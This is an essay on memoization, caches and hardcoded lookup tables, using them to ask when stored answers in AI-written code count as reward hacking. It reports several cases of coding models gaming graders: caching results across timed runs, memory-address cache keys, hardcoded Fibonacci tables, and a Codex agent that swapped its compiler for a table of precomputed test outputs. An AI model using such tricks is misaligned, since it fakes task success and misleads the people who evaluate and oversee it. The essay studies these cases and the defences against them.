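# Memoization, Caches and Lookup Tables: Does It Matter Where the Stored Answers Came From?

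## Stored answers in ordinary programs and in AI-written code

Memoization speeds up a program by storing a function's results and reusing them when the function is called again with the same arguments. It is a form of caching, which means keeping earlier results for reuse, as a web browser does when it saves a downloaded image to disk. Memoization uses more memory to save time, and introductory programming courses teach it as good practice.

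A program can also return answers that it never computed. A programmer can write "if the input is 7, return 13" into the source code, which makes 13 a *hardcoded answer*. A user who sees only inputs and outputs may be unable to tell this from memoization, since in both cases the program looks up the input and returns a stored answer. This has become a practical problem because developers now train AI models to write code by grading the code automatically, often on little more than its output and running time.

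### One function, with and without a memo table

In the Fibonacci sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each number is the sum of the two before it. A function that follows this definition needs only a few lines of Python:

```python
def fib(n):
    if n == 0: return 0
    if n == 1: return 1
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

These lines are the program's *general path*, the part that computes the answer for any valid input. They are correct but very slow. Abelson and Sussman's textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* calls the function "a terrible way to compute Fibonacci numbers" because it repeats so much work. To find fib(5), it computes fib(4) and fib(3), even though computing fib(4) already required fib(3). Stanford's course handout *Memoization* (2019) lists the calls made for fib(40): one to fib(39), two to fib(38), three to fib(37), five to fib(36), and,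 further down, 21 to fib(33).

The recursive program makes 2,692,537 calls to compute fib(30). Each call either stops at once, because n is 0 or 1, or makes exactly two further calls. The result is the sum of the ones and zeros returned by the calls that stop. Since fib(30) is 832,040, the program must reach n = 1 exactly 832,040 times. It reaches n = 0 another 514,229 times, once for each call to fib(2). That makes 1,346,269 calls that stop, which is fib(31) and matches the textbook's rule that the call tree for n has fib(n+1) leaves. A tree in which every fork has two branches has one fewer fork than leaves, so the other 1,346,268 calls fork.

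A recurrence gives the same number. If C(n) is the number of calls, then C(n) = C(n−1) + C(n−2) + 1, with C(0) = C(1) = 1. Adding 1 to both sides shows that C(n) + 1 follows the Fibonacci rule, starting from 2 and 2, so C(n) = 2·fib(n+1) − 1. Sequence *A001595* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences has this recurrence, and its term 30 is 2,692,537.

Now give the function a *memo table*, a store of results it has already computed:

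```python
table = {}

def memo_fib(n):
    if n in table:
        return table[n]
    result = n if n < 2 else memo_fib(n - 1) + memo_fib(n - 2)
    table[n] = result
    return result
```

The argument n is the *key* that the program looks up. An *entry* is a key and its stored result. A lookup that finds an entry is a *hit*, and one that finds nothing is a *miss*. After a miss, the program runs the general path and stores the result, which is the only way an entry gets into the table. *An Example on Memoization* (pz and aDu, 2000) reproduces an exercise from Abelson and Sussman's textbook in which the procedure computes a missing value "in the ordinary way" and then records it.

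With the table, fib(30) takes 59 calls. *Memoization*, a chapter of the textbook for Cornell's CS3110 course, observes that the function makes its two recursive calls only when it is about to fill an empty entry. It does this for the 29 entries from n = 2 to n = 30, which makes 58 calls, and the original call to fib(30) brings the total to 59. Of these, 31 are misses, one for each n from 0 to 30, since the program works down from 30 to 0 before it finds anything in the table. The other 28 are hits, which occur on the way back up, when each step from n = 3 to n = 30 makes its second call. For any n from 2 upwards, the total is 2n − 1, so the number of calls grows linearly with the table and exponentially without it.

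The table also saves work in a second way, which matters more for what follows. If the table is kept after the first answer, a second request for fib(30) takes a single call, which finds the stored answer immediately. The textbook exercise ends by asking whether the scheme would still work if one wrapped the finished, slow function in a table. The answers would still be right, but only the second saving would remain. The recursive calls inside would still use the slow version, so the first request for fib(30) would take all 2,692,537 calls, and only a repeat of it would be fast.

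A memo table lookup is one kind of *shortcut*, meaning code that returns answers for some inputs without running the general path. A *static table* can also serve as a shortcut. Its entries are in the source code or a data file before the program starts, and the program doesn't need to contain code to compute them.

### Tests and timing as a source of reward

Much of the training of coding models now uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes the usual recipe for code. The model writes a program, and the training system runs it on hidden test cases and gives a reward if it passes. To train for speed as well, developers also base the reward on execution time.

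Tests cover only some inputs, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* that a model can pass every test and still be wrong on every other input. Their remedy is to reward code for how much of a formal correctness proof it satisfies, which would leave little to gain from storing test answers. Under an ordinary test-based reward, a program that stores the right output for each tested input gets the same correctness score as one that computes it. If speed counts too, the stored version may well score higher.

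Timing has a different weakness, which is that it is unreliable for short programs. The original tests in the collection of problems that Chambon and colleagues used ran for 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could decide which of two programs ranked as faster. They cite earlier work in which identical code appeared to be 1.91 times faster than itself. One response is to average several runs of each program. Another is to count the processor instructions that the program executes instead of timing it. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) supports counting instructions, and puts the average variation at about 0.03% for instruction counts, against 12% for physical time.

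Neither measure accounts for caches. If the grader runs the same program on the same input ten times in one process, a program with a cache can do the work once and look up the answer the other nine times. Counting instructions does not help, because a lookup executes fewer instructions than recomputing the answer.

Developers call a solution a *reward hack* when it earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to elicit. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes cases from training on software repair. Some agents downloaded a later version of the project's source, which already contained the fix, and the report also mentions solutions recovered from cached files. The fix may be perfectly good code, but the report objects to where it came from, because passing the tests this way does not show that the agent worked out the repair from the bug report.

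### Two examples from the Qwen team

One project at Alibaba showed both weaknesses. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, August 2025) describes training Qwen-2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write code that is both correct and fast. The team first tuned it on pairs of better and worse solutions, choosing nine-tenths of the pairs for correctness and one-tenth for speed. They then applied reinforcement learning on 790 problems from the programming-exercise site LeetCode and 2,978 synthetic ones. The method worked by their own benchmarks. Averaged over two test suites, the share of problems solved rose from 77.37% to 87.55%, and the efficiency score rose from 76.18 to 83.93.

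Each solution's reward depends on how it compares with other solutions to the same problem. A solution that fails any test gets 0. Among those that pass, the one with the most processor instructions gets 1.0 and the one with the fewest gets up to 2.0, with the rest spaced between them on a logarithmic scale. Suppose, as an invented example, that the slowest correct solution executes 10 million instructions and an honest improvement executes 5 million. If the logarithm is natural, the improvement gets about 1.69. If a third solution lowers its average to 2 million by reusing answers between runs, it gets the full 2.0, and the honest improvement drops to about 1.43 even though its code hasn't changed.

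Feng and colleagues print two programs that their model wrote, and label both as reward hacking.

One is a palindrome checker. It strips the punctuation from a string, puts the letters in lower case and compares the result with its reverse. That is an ordinary general path, but above it the model had written `@lru_cache(maxsize=None)`, Python's ready-made memo table. According to the Python documentation's *functools* page, this line stores the function's results in a dictionary keyed by its arguments, and with this setting the dictionary can grow without limit. Unlike the Fibonacci function, the checker never calls itself, so the table can't save work within a single check, only when the same string is checked again.

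The evaluation did repeat the same input. To get stable measurements, the team's script warmed up the system and then averaged several runs, and the cache carried results over from one run to the next. Feng and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of isolation between evaluations of the same code. The script presumably even kept one object alive throughout. The checker is a method, a function attached to an object, and as *Don't wrap instance methods with 'functools.lru_cache' decorator in Python* explains, the cache then includes the object itself in the key, so a fresh object for each run would ordinarily have produced only misses. A user who checks a thousand different strings would get a thousand misses from this program, along with a slight overhead from the table.

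The other program looks up Fibonacci numbers instead of computing them. Its dictionary, `fib_dict`, pairs each n from 0 to 30 with its Fibonacci number, ending at 832040. The function body is one line that returns the entry for n. It has no code to calculate other values, so fib(31) stops the program with an error. According to Feng and colleagues, the model built the table from knowledge it picked up in pre-training, when it learned from large amounts of text, and the table passed because the tests covered so few inputs. They add that such solutions failed on new inputs and sometimes gave wrong results.

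That last criticism may not apply to the printed program. Its layout matches LeetCode's template, and LeetCode problems made up part of the training data, so the exercise is probably LeetCode's *Fibonacci Number*. That problem limits n to values from 0 to 30. If that is the exercise, the dictionary is correct on every input the problem allows, and "limited test cases" is an odd description of what went wrong.

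Feng and colleagues give one example of each behavior and don't count how often either occurred, so the paper cannot show how common they are. It also doesn't separate them very sharply. It describes the model in the second behavior as using dictionaries to "hard-code or memoize" solutions, as if the two words meant much the same. But the palindrome checker filled its table by running its own code on each string, while the Fibonacci program received its table ready-made. *PerfAgent* (2026) and *SWE-fficiency* (2025) also treat caches that programs fill for themselves, like the checker's, as reward hacks.

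In the Fibonacci example, a single call to `memo_fib(30)` fills the memo table with 31 entries, for n from 0 to 30, that match the 31 entries of `fib_dict`. Most programmers would readily accept the memo table but would at least want to ask about `fib_dict`. Under one proposed rule, a lookup shortcut is acceptable if its contents come from the code's own general path, which would justify that reaction. But the palindrome checker also satisfies the rule, and the original evaluation counted it as a hack. It is therefore unclear whether the origin of the stored answers separates legitimate shortcuts from illegitimate ones.

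## When a memo table returns what the general computation would return

A memo table is useful only if its answers match those of the general computation. The idea that a program could use the two interchangeably goes back to Donald Michie. In *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning*, Michie (1968) wanted programs to become more efficient as they ran, through a simple form of rote learning. He distinguished a function from both the procedure that computes it and a table of its values. The factorial of 5 is 120 whether a program calculates it or looks it up. He therefore proposed giving each function a "rule part" that computes values and a "rote part" that looks them up, and letting the machine choose between them each time.

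Robin Popplestone, who wrote the memo routines, later summarized Michie's article. Popplestone's summary, *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning* (1998), quotes Michie on how the table grows: "each evaluation by rule adds a fresh entry to the rote." Michie compared this to a person who often has to work out highest common factors and keeps the answers in a card index. To memoize the factorial function, a programmer wrote one line, `newmemo(fact,100,nonop=) -> fact`, which replaced the function with a version whose table held at most 100 entries and used "=" to match keys.

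Michie also let the table influence the rule. He wrote that the rule might modify itself to agree better with the rote, and the summary adds, in square brackets, that someone may have set up or changed the rote independently of the rule. The bracketed words may be Popplestone's gloss, but the sentence is hard to make sense of without them, because a rote filled only by the rule would normally agree with it already. So the 1968 scheme seems to have allowed tables from elsewhere, and in that case the table was the standard for the rule.

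Michie's main precedent was a program that played checkers on an IBM 704 computer, which Samuel (1959) describes in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached with a formula, and worked backwards to choose a move. It also saved positions from its games on magnetic tape with their scores, eventually more than 53,000 of them. Rodney Brooks remarks in *Machine Learning Explained* that programmers would now call this memoization.

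A stored answer can differ from what a fresh computation would return, even when the same program produced it. Samuel's checkers program saved positions and their scores on tape. Suppose the program always looks three moves ahead, and at the end of one search it meets a position it saved in an earlier game. Instead of applying its scoring formula to that position, it reads the saved score, which already reflects a search of three further moves, so it has in effect looked six moves ahead. Samuel wanted this difference because it made the program play better, but most programmers who add a memo table want it to change only the program's speed.

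### The invariant and its proof

A table T for a function f is correct if T[k] = f(k) for every key k in T. This condition should be an *invariant*, meaning that it stays true throughout the program's run. *Verified Memoization and Dynamic Programming* (Wimmer, Hu and Nipkow, 2018) uses the same definition and calls such a table *consistent* with f. The definition applies only to keys in the table, so an empty table is consistent, and deleting an entry can't make a consistent table inconsistent. A program that runs short of memory can therefore delete entries and still return correct results, though it may take longer.

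The proof is short for a function that never calls itself. After a miss, the program computes f(k) and stores that value, so every new entry is correct.

Recursion makes this less obvious, because the code that computes a new entry reads older ones, and a mistake could spread. If someone put 56 instead of 55 into the Fibonacci table for n = 10, `memo_fib(11)` would return 90 instead of 89, and `memo_fib(12)` would return 146 instead of 144. The error grows like the Fibonacci numbers and reaches 10,946 at n = 30.

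If a memo table starts empty and only the function f writes to it, we can show that every entry is correct by induction over the stores, in the order the program makes them. We assume that all earlier stores were correct and that the program is about to store a result r under the key k. It obtained r by running the body of f, which may have used the results of recursive calls that have already ended. Each of those results came from an earlier store, because a hit returns an existing entry and a miss stores its result just before returning it. The results are therefore correct by assumption, so r = f(k) and the new entry is correct too. The argument also covers the first store, whose call can't have used any recursive results because they would have required an earlier store.

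`memo_fib(30)`, for example, stores the entry for n = 1 first, then 0, then 2, 3 and so on up to 30. Each entry depends only on entries already in the table.

*Selective Memoization* (Acar, Blelloch and Harper, 2011), the extended version of a 2003 conference paper, proves a lemma that no inner call can fill the entry for k while the program is still working out f(k). To fill that entry, the inner call would have to reach the same computation with the same inputs, which would reach it again, and so on without end, so the original call would never produce a result to store. The proof covers only calls that finish. If a function loops forever without a table, adding one will not reliably make it finish.

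### What the proof takes for granted

The Fibonacci function satisfies every assumption in this proof, which makes the assumptions easy to miss. Many ordinary functions violate at least one.

The function f must be *pure*, meaning that its result depends only on its arguments and it changes nothing else. Suppose `roll(6)` simulates a six-sided die. If it is memoized and the first call returns 4, every later call will also return 4. The invariant has no meaning here because "f(k)" doesn't refer to a single value. Memoizing a function that acts on the world causes a different problem. If `send_invoice("Smith")` sends a letter and returns "sent", a second call returns "sent" from the table without sending another letter.

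The key must also contain everything that affects the result. A *hidden input* is something that affects the result but is missing from the key, such as a setting, a file or the time. Suppose `price(100)` adds sales tax at a rate read from the program's settings. At 20% it returns 120, which the table stores. If the shop then changes the rate to 25%, the right answer is 125, but the table still returns 120. The function becomes pure once the tax rate counts as a second argument, so adding the rate to the key fixes the table.

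Programmers could put everything they can think of into the key, which would never produce a wrong answer but would cause needless misses. Acar and colleagues give the example of a function f(x, y, z) that computes its result from y if x is positive and from z otherwise. After a program has computed f(7, 11, 20), the same entry could serve f(7, 11, 30) and even f(4, 11, 50), because the result depends only on x being positive and y being 11. A table keyed on the three exact arguments would miss both times.

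MFL is a small programming language in which a function must explicitly open each part of its input before using it. The language records which parts the function opened, or which case of a test it took, and uses that record as the memo table key instead of the full arguments. The type checker rejects a function that computes its result from a part it hasn't opened. A program therefore fails to compile if the programmer forgets that a result depends on an argument. In most languages, the same program would run and sometimes return wrong answers.

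Another assumption is that different inputs get different keys. Suppose a function takes two strings and returns the length of the first, and the programmer builds the key by joining the strings. A call with "ab" and "c" stores 2 under the key "abc". A later call with "a" and "bc" has the same key, so it returns 2 instead of 1. Acar and colleagues avoid this by requiring an *injective* function, which gives every value of a type its own number. They point out that the opposite mistake, treating two equal inputs as different, is harmless because the program only repeats some work.

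Two inputs may share a key if f gives the same result for both. Samuel used this to nearly halve the number of positions his program had to save. Before storing a position with White to move, the program swapped the colors, so that every saved position had Black to move. The swap was safe because the scoring treated the two sides symmetrically.

Even with a perfect key, an entry can go wrong after the program has stored it. In Python, a function that returns a list usually hands the caller the list itself, not a copy. Suppose that `primes_up_to` has a memo table:

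```python
a = primes_up_to(10)    # computes and stores [2, 3, 5, 7]
a.append(9)             # changes the list in the table too
b = primes_up_to(10)    # returns [2, 3, 5, 7, 9]
```

The function computed the correct list, but the caller accidentally changed the stored value, so later callers receive the altered list. Returning a fresh copy each time prevents this, as does storing a tuple, which Python programs can't modify.

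The last difficulty is the *stale entry*, which was right when the program stored it but is now wrong because something it depended on has changed. If `word_count("notes.txt")` returns 250 and the user then adds a paragraph to the file, the table still returns 250. The file's contents are another hidden input, but to add them to the key the program would have to read the whole file, which is most of the work of counting its words. Programs therefore more often delete the entry when they detect that the file has changed. The function's own code can change too. After a bug fix, a cache on disk will keep returning the old version's wrong answers until someone clears it.

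Samuel had a similar problem in a second set of experiments, in which the checkers program adjusted its scoring formula during play. After each move, the program compared a saved score for an earlier position with a newer score based on looking ahead. At first, the saved score came from the formula before its latest adjustment, so the comparison mixed two versions of the formula. This made the results oscillate, much as an electrical circuit does when its feedback arrives too late. Samuel fixed the problem by having the program recompute the earlier position's score with the adjusted formula and save the new score.

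In the tax rate, joined strings and edited file examples, the general path computed every stored value, and each was right for the input that produced it. The wrong answers came from returning those values for a different input or at a later time.

### GPU code that used addresses as keys

The clearest case of this in AI-written code comes from programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to speed up GPU code. The tasks were the 250 problems in the KernelBench benchmark, each of which comes with a reference program. The reward was the reference program's running time divided by the new program's, so a program that ran twice as fast scored 2.

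Some of the programs that the model wrote kept a cache of earlier results. The inputs were *tensors*, which are large arrays of numbers, and the cache key was the memory address at which the input tensor began. A small function with the same flaw looks like this:

```python
cache = {}

def double(x):
    key = x.data_ptr()         # the address where x begins
    if key not in cache:
        cache[key] = 2 * x     # the general path
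    return cache[key]
```

Two calls are enough to get a wrong answer:

```python
x = torch.tensor([1.0, 2.0])
double(x)                              # [2, 4], correct
x.copy_(torch.tensor([10.0, 20.0]))    # new numbers, same address
double(x)                              # [2, 4]; should be [20, 40]
```

On the first call the table is empty, so the function doubles the numbers and stores the result. The next line writes new numbers into the same memory. On the second call the address matches, and the function returns the old result without reading the new numbers.

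This can happen even if a program never overwrites a tensor. PyTorch, the library these programs use, keeps freed memory for reuse, so a new tensor with different numbers can begin at the address of one that no longer exists.

Li and colleagues point out that the programs should have failed their correctness checks. They tested each program on 1,000 random inputs because they considered the five used in earlier work too few. But the check accepts any output close enough to the reference output at every position, and in a few cases the wrong cached output passed.

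They don't say which tasks these were, but it could happen with a task that asks for the average of a million random numbers between 0 and 1. The answer for almost any input is very near 0.5, and the answers for two different inputs typically differ by about 0.0004. If the check allows a difference of 0.01, it will almost always accept the answer for the previous input.

Li and colleagues don't say how many programs used caching, but they report that 82 of the 250 generated programs used a different exploit, moving work to where the timer didn't measure it. They now instruct the model in the training prompt not to cache or reuse earlier results and to execute the code in full on every run. This is stricter than correctness requires, since it also forbids caches whose keys ensure a correct result.

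Engineers at NVIDIA found the same kind of cache while building a benchmark of 235 GPU problems. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) report in *SOL-ExecBench* that AI agents wrote programs that computed a result once, during the correctness check, and stored it in a global dictionary under the input's address. In the timed runs, the programs just copied the stored result. This worked because the benchmark ran each program many times. If those runs all used the same numbers at the same address, the copied results would have been correct, and the flaw would have appeared only when someone used the program on other data.

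Lin and colleagues responded by changing the addresses. Before every timed run, their test system copies the inputs to a location 256 bytes further along in memory. A cache keyed on addresses then misses on every run, and the program has to compute the result.

This defense doesn't affect a cache keyed on the numbers themselves, because the copies contain the same numbers. For less direct forms of caching, the benchmark relies on a language model that reads each program before it runs. The reviewers flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking, but this figure covers every kind of hack, and the paper doesn't report a figure for caches alone.

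A key made from the numbers would have been correct, but the programs likely used addresses for speed. Acar and colleagues note that comparing two large structures can mean going through them completely, which can cancel out the benefit of a memo table. To look up a tensor by its contents, the program has to read every number in it, which takes almost as much work as doubling the numbers. Reading an address takes almost no time, whatever the tensor's size.

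Addresses can be good keys under other conditions. In MFL, a programmer can put a value such as a list into a *box*, which receives a unique tag that the memo table can use as its key. Acar and colleagues use this to memoize Quicksort, which sorts a list by splitting it into smaller lists and sorting those. A memoized helper function ensures that the program keeps only one copy of each smaller list, so equal lists always have equal tags. If the program sorts a list of n numbers and then sorts it again with one new number at the front, it finds most of the smaller lists already sorted. The second sort takes time proportional to n on average, whereas sorting from scratch would take time proportional to n log n.

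The tags are safe because no MFL program can change a value after creating it and no two boxes have the same tag. The GPU programs used the same technique with tensor addresses, but neither condition holds there because programs constantly overwrite and reuse GPU memory.

### Wrong entries that chess programmers accept

Chess programmers knowingly use keys that can't be unique. A program that looks several moves ahead often reaches the same position through different orders of moves, so it keeps a *transposition table* of positions it has already searched. To save space and time, it identifies each position by a *signature*, a fixed-length number computed from the board. The Chessprogramming Wiki explains that these signatures have far too few bits to distinguish all reachable positions. Some positions must therefore share a signature, and a *key collision* occurs when the program treats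 two of them as the same.

Ordinary hash tables also turn their keys into shorter numbers, but a Python dictionary, for example, then compares the full keys before it reports a hit, a step that chess programs skip. A collision in the dictionary takes a little extra time but never gives a wrong answer.

Suppose the signature has 64 bits, and the program uses 30 of them to choose one of about a billion slots. It then compares the remaining 34 bits with those of the stored entry. If the slot holds a different position, the chance of a false match is 1 in 2^34, or about 1 in 17 billion. A program that makes 10 million such lookups per second would use a wrong entry only about once every half hour. If it stores only part of the signature, false matches become much more common. The program can partly guard against this by accepting an entry only if the move stored with it is possible on the current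 board.

Most wrong entries in a chess program's table do no damage. If a collision makes a move look worse than it is, the program usually has another move about as good, so the score of the position hardly changes. If a collision makes a move look better than it is, the score of that position rises, but the search assumes that the opponent will avoid the position if possible.

*A Tricky Position For Chess Programs*, a web page about one endgame, says errors are "minimaxed away" within a few levels of the search. An error is more likely to reach the top in unusual positions with long sequences of forced moves. The page also mentions a paper in which Robert Hyatt and Anthony Cozzie, who wrote champion chess programs, found that even a high rate of collisions usually has little effect on playing strength. The page's author knew of only one high-level game that a major program had lost because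 of a reproducible collision.

*Computer Chess*, a research page from the University at Buffalo, gives a blunter reason for leaving out safeguards, which is that a bad entry can at worst lose one game. It shows an example, caused by a bad table, of the program GnuChess reporting a lead of almost a rook and three pawns.

This seems a reasonable tradeoff for chess, because the programmers want strong moves, not exact scores, and they have measured how much the errors weaken play. It would be much harder to defend in the GPU tasks, where the whole job is to match the output of a reference program. The errors there were also far less random. GPU programs routinely reuse memory, so an address-keyed cache can repeatedly return wrong answers in ordinary use.

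### What formal proofs establish

Two of the works already mentioned contain full proofs that memoization leaves a program's results unchanged. The main theorem of Acar and colleagues states that any complete MFL program that passes the type checker gives the same result with memo tables as without them, provided the tables start empty and the memoized run finishes. The proof generalizes the induction above by showing that, at each step, every entry in every table matches what the ordinary computation would produce.

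They also prove that memo tables slow a program down by no more than a constant factor on average, even if the program never reuses a result.

The guarantee is weaker outside MFL. Acar and colleagues also wrote a library for Standard ML, whose type system can't enforce MFL's rules about opening inputs. The library would need run-time checks to enforce them, but the version printed in their paper omits these checks. The library also uses a function supplied by the programmer to turn each value into a numerical key, without checking that the function is injective. A programmer who supplied a function like `data_ptr` for memory that the program overwrites would get wrong answers, as the GPU programs did.

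Wimmer and colleagues built a memoization tool in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. A user defines a recursive function, and the tool writes a memoized version and proves that the two agree. The work is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library of such proofs, under the title *Monad Memo DP*. They compare their 120-line version of a parsing algorithm with an earlier project that memoized the same algorithm by hand and proved it correct in about 1,000 lines.

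The tool requires very little of the table. A lookup must not add entries, and storing a value v under a key k may add only that one entry. The table may discard entries, which is useful for problems such as edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one word into another. The usual method fills in a grid row by row, and each row depends only on the one before it. Wimmer and colleagues prove the method correct with a table that keeps just the last two rows. That table splits each key into two parts, and the proof requires that no two different keys agree in both parts, a condition that the joined strings violated.

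The tool needs some preparation before it can handle functions that take other functions as arguments, and it sometimes fails to show automatically that the memoized version finishes. More fundamentally, it applies only to functions in Isabelle's logic, which are pure by definition. They can't read a clock, open a file or overwrite one of their arguments. Most of the failures described above can't occur there, and the proof doesn't help a Python programmer rule them out. Python gives no warning when it memoizes a function that depends on the tax rate.

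The central theorem of Wimmer and colleagues guarantees a correct result and a table that is still consistent with f, provided the table was consistent with f at the start. The table doesn't have to start empty. If someone correctly copied the first thirty Fibonacci numbers from a book into the table, the theorem would still apply. Starting with an empty table has the advantage that there are no copied entries to check.

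## The argument that a table filled by the general path is legitimate

Thirty Fibonacci numbers copied correctly from a book work as well as thirty that the program computed. A user who only wants right answers has no reason to ask where a table came from. Graders do have a reason, because they use a few dozen tests to judge how a program would do on every other input. Under the *origin test*, a lookup shortcut is legitimate if the code's own general path produced its contents. The test is meant to separate ordinary memoization from programs that merely store the tested answers.

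Several recent papers give similar rules to language models that review code for reward hacks. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) defines hardcoding as code "whose answers come from the test cases instead of from a computation." Under the review instructions in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), an agent fails if it reproduces "a graded value it never computed."

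*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) describes AI agents that tried to reproduce published results in social science. A model searched their scripts for reported numbers with "no computation path from the dataset." It classed 293 of the 335 runs as clean. The other 42 received lower grades on average, so there is no sign that typing in numbers helped the agents.

### What the words could mean

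A table contains keys and values. The test is usually about the values, such as whether the general path computed 832040 for the key 30. In a memo table, the calls that the program receives determine which keys are present, such as why there is an entry for 30 and none for 31. If a programmer fills the table in advance, the programmer chooses the keys, perhaps after reading the test file. The argument below is about values, and the keys need separate treatment.

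A general path can include a line that returns a fixed answer, such as `if n == 0: return 0` at the start of the Fibonacci function. Ustaomeroglu and Qu make an exception for code that treats small inputs specially "as part of a real algorithm," which would cover this line.

The word *own* is harder to apply. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, including building a C compiler, and let them see only some of the tests. One agent, OpenAI's Codex, ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard C compiler already installed on the machine, and stored the expected outputs in a 2,900-line table. The finished "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output.

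GCC is about as general as a path can be, and it actually computed every value in the table. The table fails the origin test only because GCC wasn't the agent's compiler. If the agent had submitted a program that called GCC each time, the program would have handled nearly any C program, but it still wouldn't have been what the task asked for. Yet programmers call other people's code constantly, and using Python's built-in sorting function is fine unless the exercise was to write a sorting function. Whether a path is the code's own therefore depends on what the task asks the agent to build.

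"Own" might also refer to the agent. An agent could compute 31 Fibonacci numbers with a scratch script, paste them into its submission and delete the script. It would have computed every value, so the rule about graded values it "never computed" wouldn't obviously apply. The submission would still fail the origin test because it would contain no general path.

### Two readings of "come from"

On a *historical* reading, the general path must have produced each entry, while on a *reproducibility* reading, it must produce the same entry if someone runs it on that key now.

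A stored answer can satisfy either of these readings and fail the other. After the tax change in the previous section, the stored price satisfies the historical reading, since the general path did compute it, but fails the reproducibility reading. Results in the address-keyed caches that Li and colleagues found can fail it in the same way.

For the opposite case, take the `fib_dict` program that Feng and colleagues printed. It has no general path, so it fails on either reading. But suppose the model had put a working function underneath:

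```python
def fib(n):
    if n in fib_dict:
        return fib_dict[n]
    return memo_fib(n)
```

The dictionary would fail the historical reading because the 31 values would still have come from the model's memory, but it would pass the reproducibility reading because `memo_fib` returns the same 31 numbers.

The reproducibility reading is the same as the correctness condition from the previous section, T[k] = f(k), so it doesn't depend on how the table was filled. Anyone can check it by running the general path on every key, which is quick for 31 Fibonacci numbers but may take days for a table that was slow to fill.

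Knowing a table's history can save that work when the conditions of the proof in the previous section hold. So the historical reading seems most useful as evidence for the reproducibility reading, but it is poor evidence when the function has a hidden input.

### The argument and the emptied table

The case for accepting tables that pass the origin test has four steps:

1. The general path already determines every value that it puts in the table. An entry therefore adds no answer that the program couldn't have given without it.
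2. Emptying the table therefore changes the program's speed and not its answers.
3. Passing the correctness tests is therefore evidence about the general path, even when the program answered from the table.
4. The shortcut therefore doesn't misrepresent what the code can do.

The argument depends on the reproducibility reading. If we know only that the general path once produced an entry, emptying the table might change the answer, as it does with the tax rate.

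Emptying the table shows the difference between memoization and hardcoding. Emptying the memo table of `memo_fib` after every request makes repeated requests slower, but they still return the same number. Emptying `fib_dict` in the program that Feng and colleagues printed causes an error for all 31 inputs that used to work, because every answer the program could give was in the table.

| Table | Did the general path produce the entries? | Would it produce them now? | What emptying does to the answers |
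|---|---|---|---|
| Memo table of `memo_fib` | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| `price` after the tax change | Yes | No | 120 becomes 125 |
| `fib_dict` above a working function | No | Yes | Nothing |
| `fib_dict` alone | No | No | Every call fails |

The last two columns agree in every row, but the historical column doesn't match them. Someone who accepts the emptied-table argument therefore has no reason to reject `fib_dict` once it has a working function underneath, wherever the numbers came from.

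Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, use a rule of this kind. They had a language model label code edits, and told it to accept "memoization used for efficiency that does not change outputs." The rule is about what the table does and leaves out who filled it. Some of their tasks had contradictory tests, which expected two different outputs for the same input. No honest function can pass such tests, but a function that remembers earlier calls can:

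```python
seen = set()

def f(x):
    if x in seen:
        return 5
    seen.add(x)
    return 4
```

If someone empties the set `seen` between two calls to `f(1)`, the second call returns 4 instead of 5, so `seen` affects the output even though it looks a little like a cache. Meek and colleagues' instructions accordingly list caches "used to alternate outputs" among the hacks.

The compiler task gives some evidence for the step from test results to the general path. Before Codex produced its lookup table, it had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines in the same run. Zhao and colleagues report that the compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The visible score was a fair guide to the hidden score only for the compiler, which had a general path. The search procedure kept the table because it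 ranked programs by their visible scores.

### A general path that is wrong or only looks general

A table filled by a faulty general path will repeat its faults. If a function wrongly counts 1 as a prime number, its memo table will store that mistake, and emptying the table won't correct it. The argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on the answers being right. A test that includes the number 1 will expose the mistake with or without the table.

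Evidence about the general path may be weak. In another of the tasks that Zhao and colleagues set, agents built a SQL database. One agent's program had no table of answers, and it passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and group rows, but it couldn't group by a column that came from a join. The visible tests tried one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined them. A rule about lookup tables wouldn't have caught failures like this, which Zhao and colleagues found were much more common than deliberate exploits.

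A more awkward case is a path that only looks general. Suppose the tests for a prime-number function use the inputs 2, 7, 9, 10 and 15:

```python
@lru_cache(maxsize=None)
def is_prime(n):
    if n == 9: return False
    if n == 15: return False
    return n == 2 or n % 2 == 1
```

This passes all five tests but wrongly classifies 21 as prime. It has a memo table, the function computed every entry in it, and emptying the table doesn't change the output. But the answers are hardcoded in the path that fills the table rather than in the table itself. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing coding benchmarks, lists such "chains keyed on exactly the inputs the tests use" as a sign that a program has been fitted to its tests.

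The origin test gives the right result here only if a reviewer first decides that the path isn't general, and the reviewer would have to judge that even if the program had no table. So the test lets a reviewer who already trusts the general path extend that trust to a table, but it doesn't detect hardcoding by itself.

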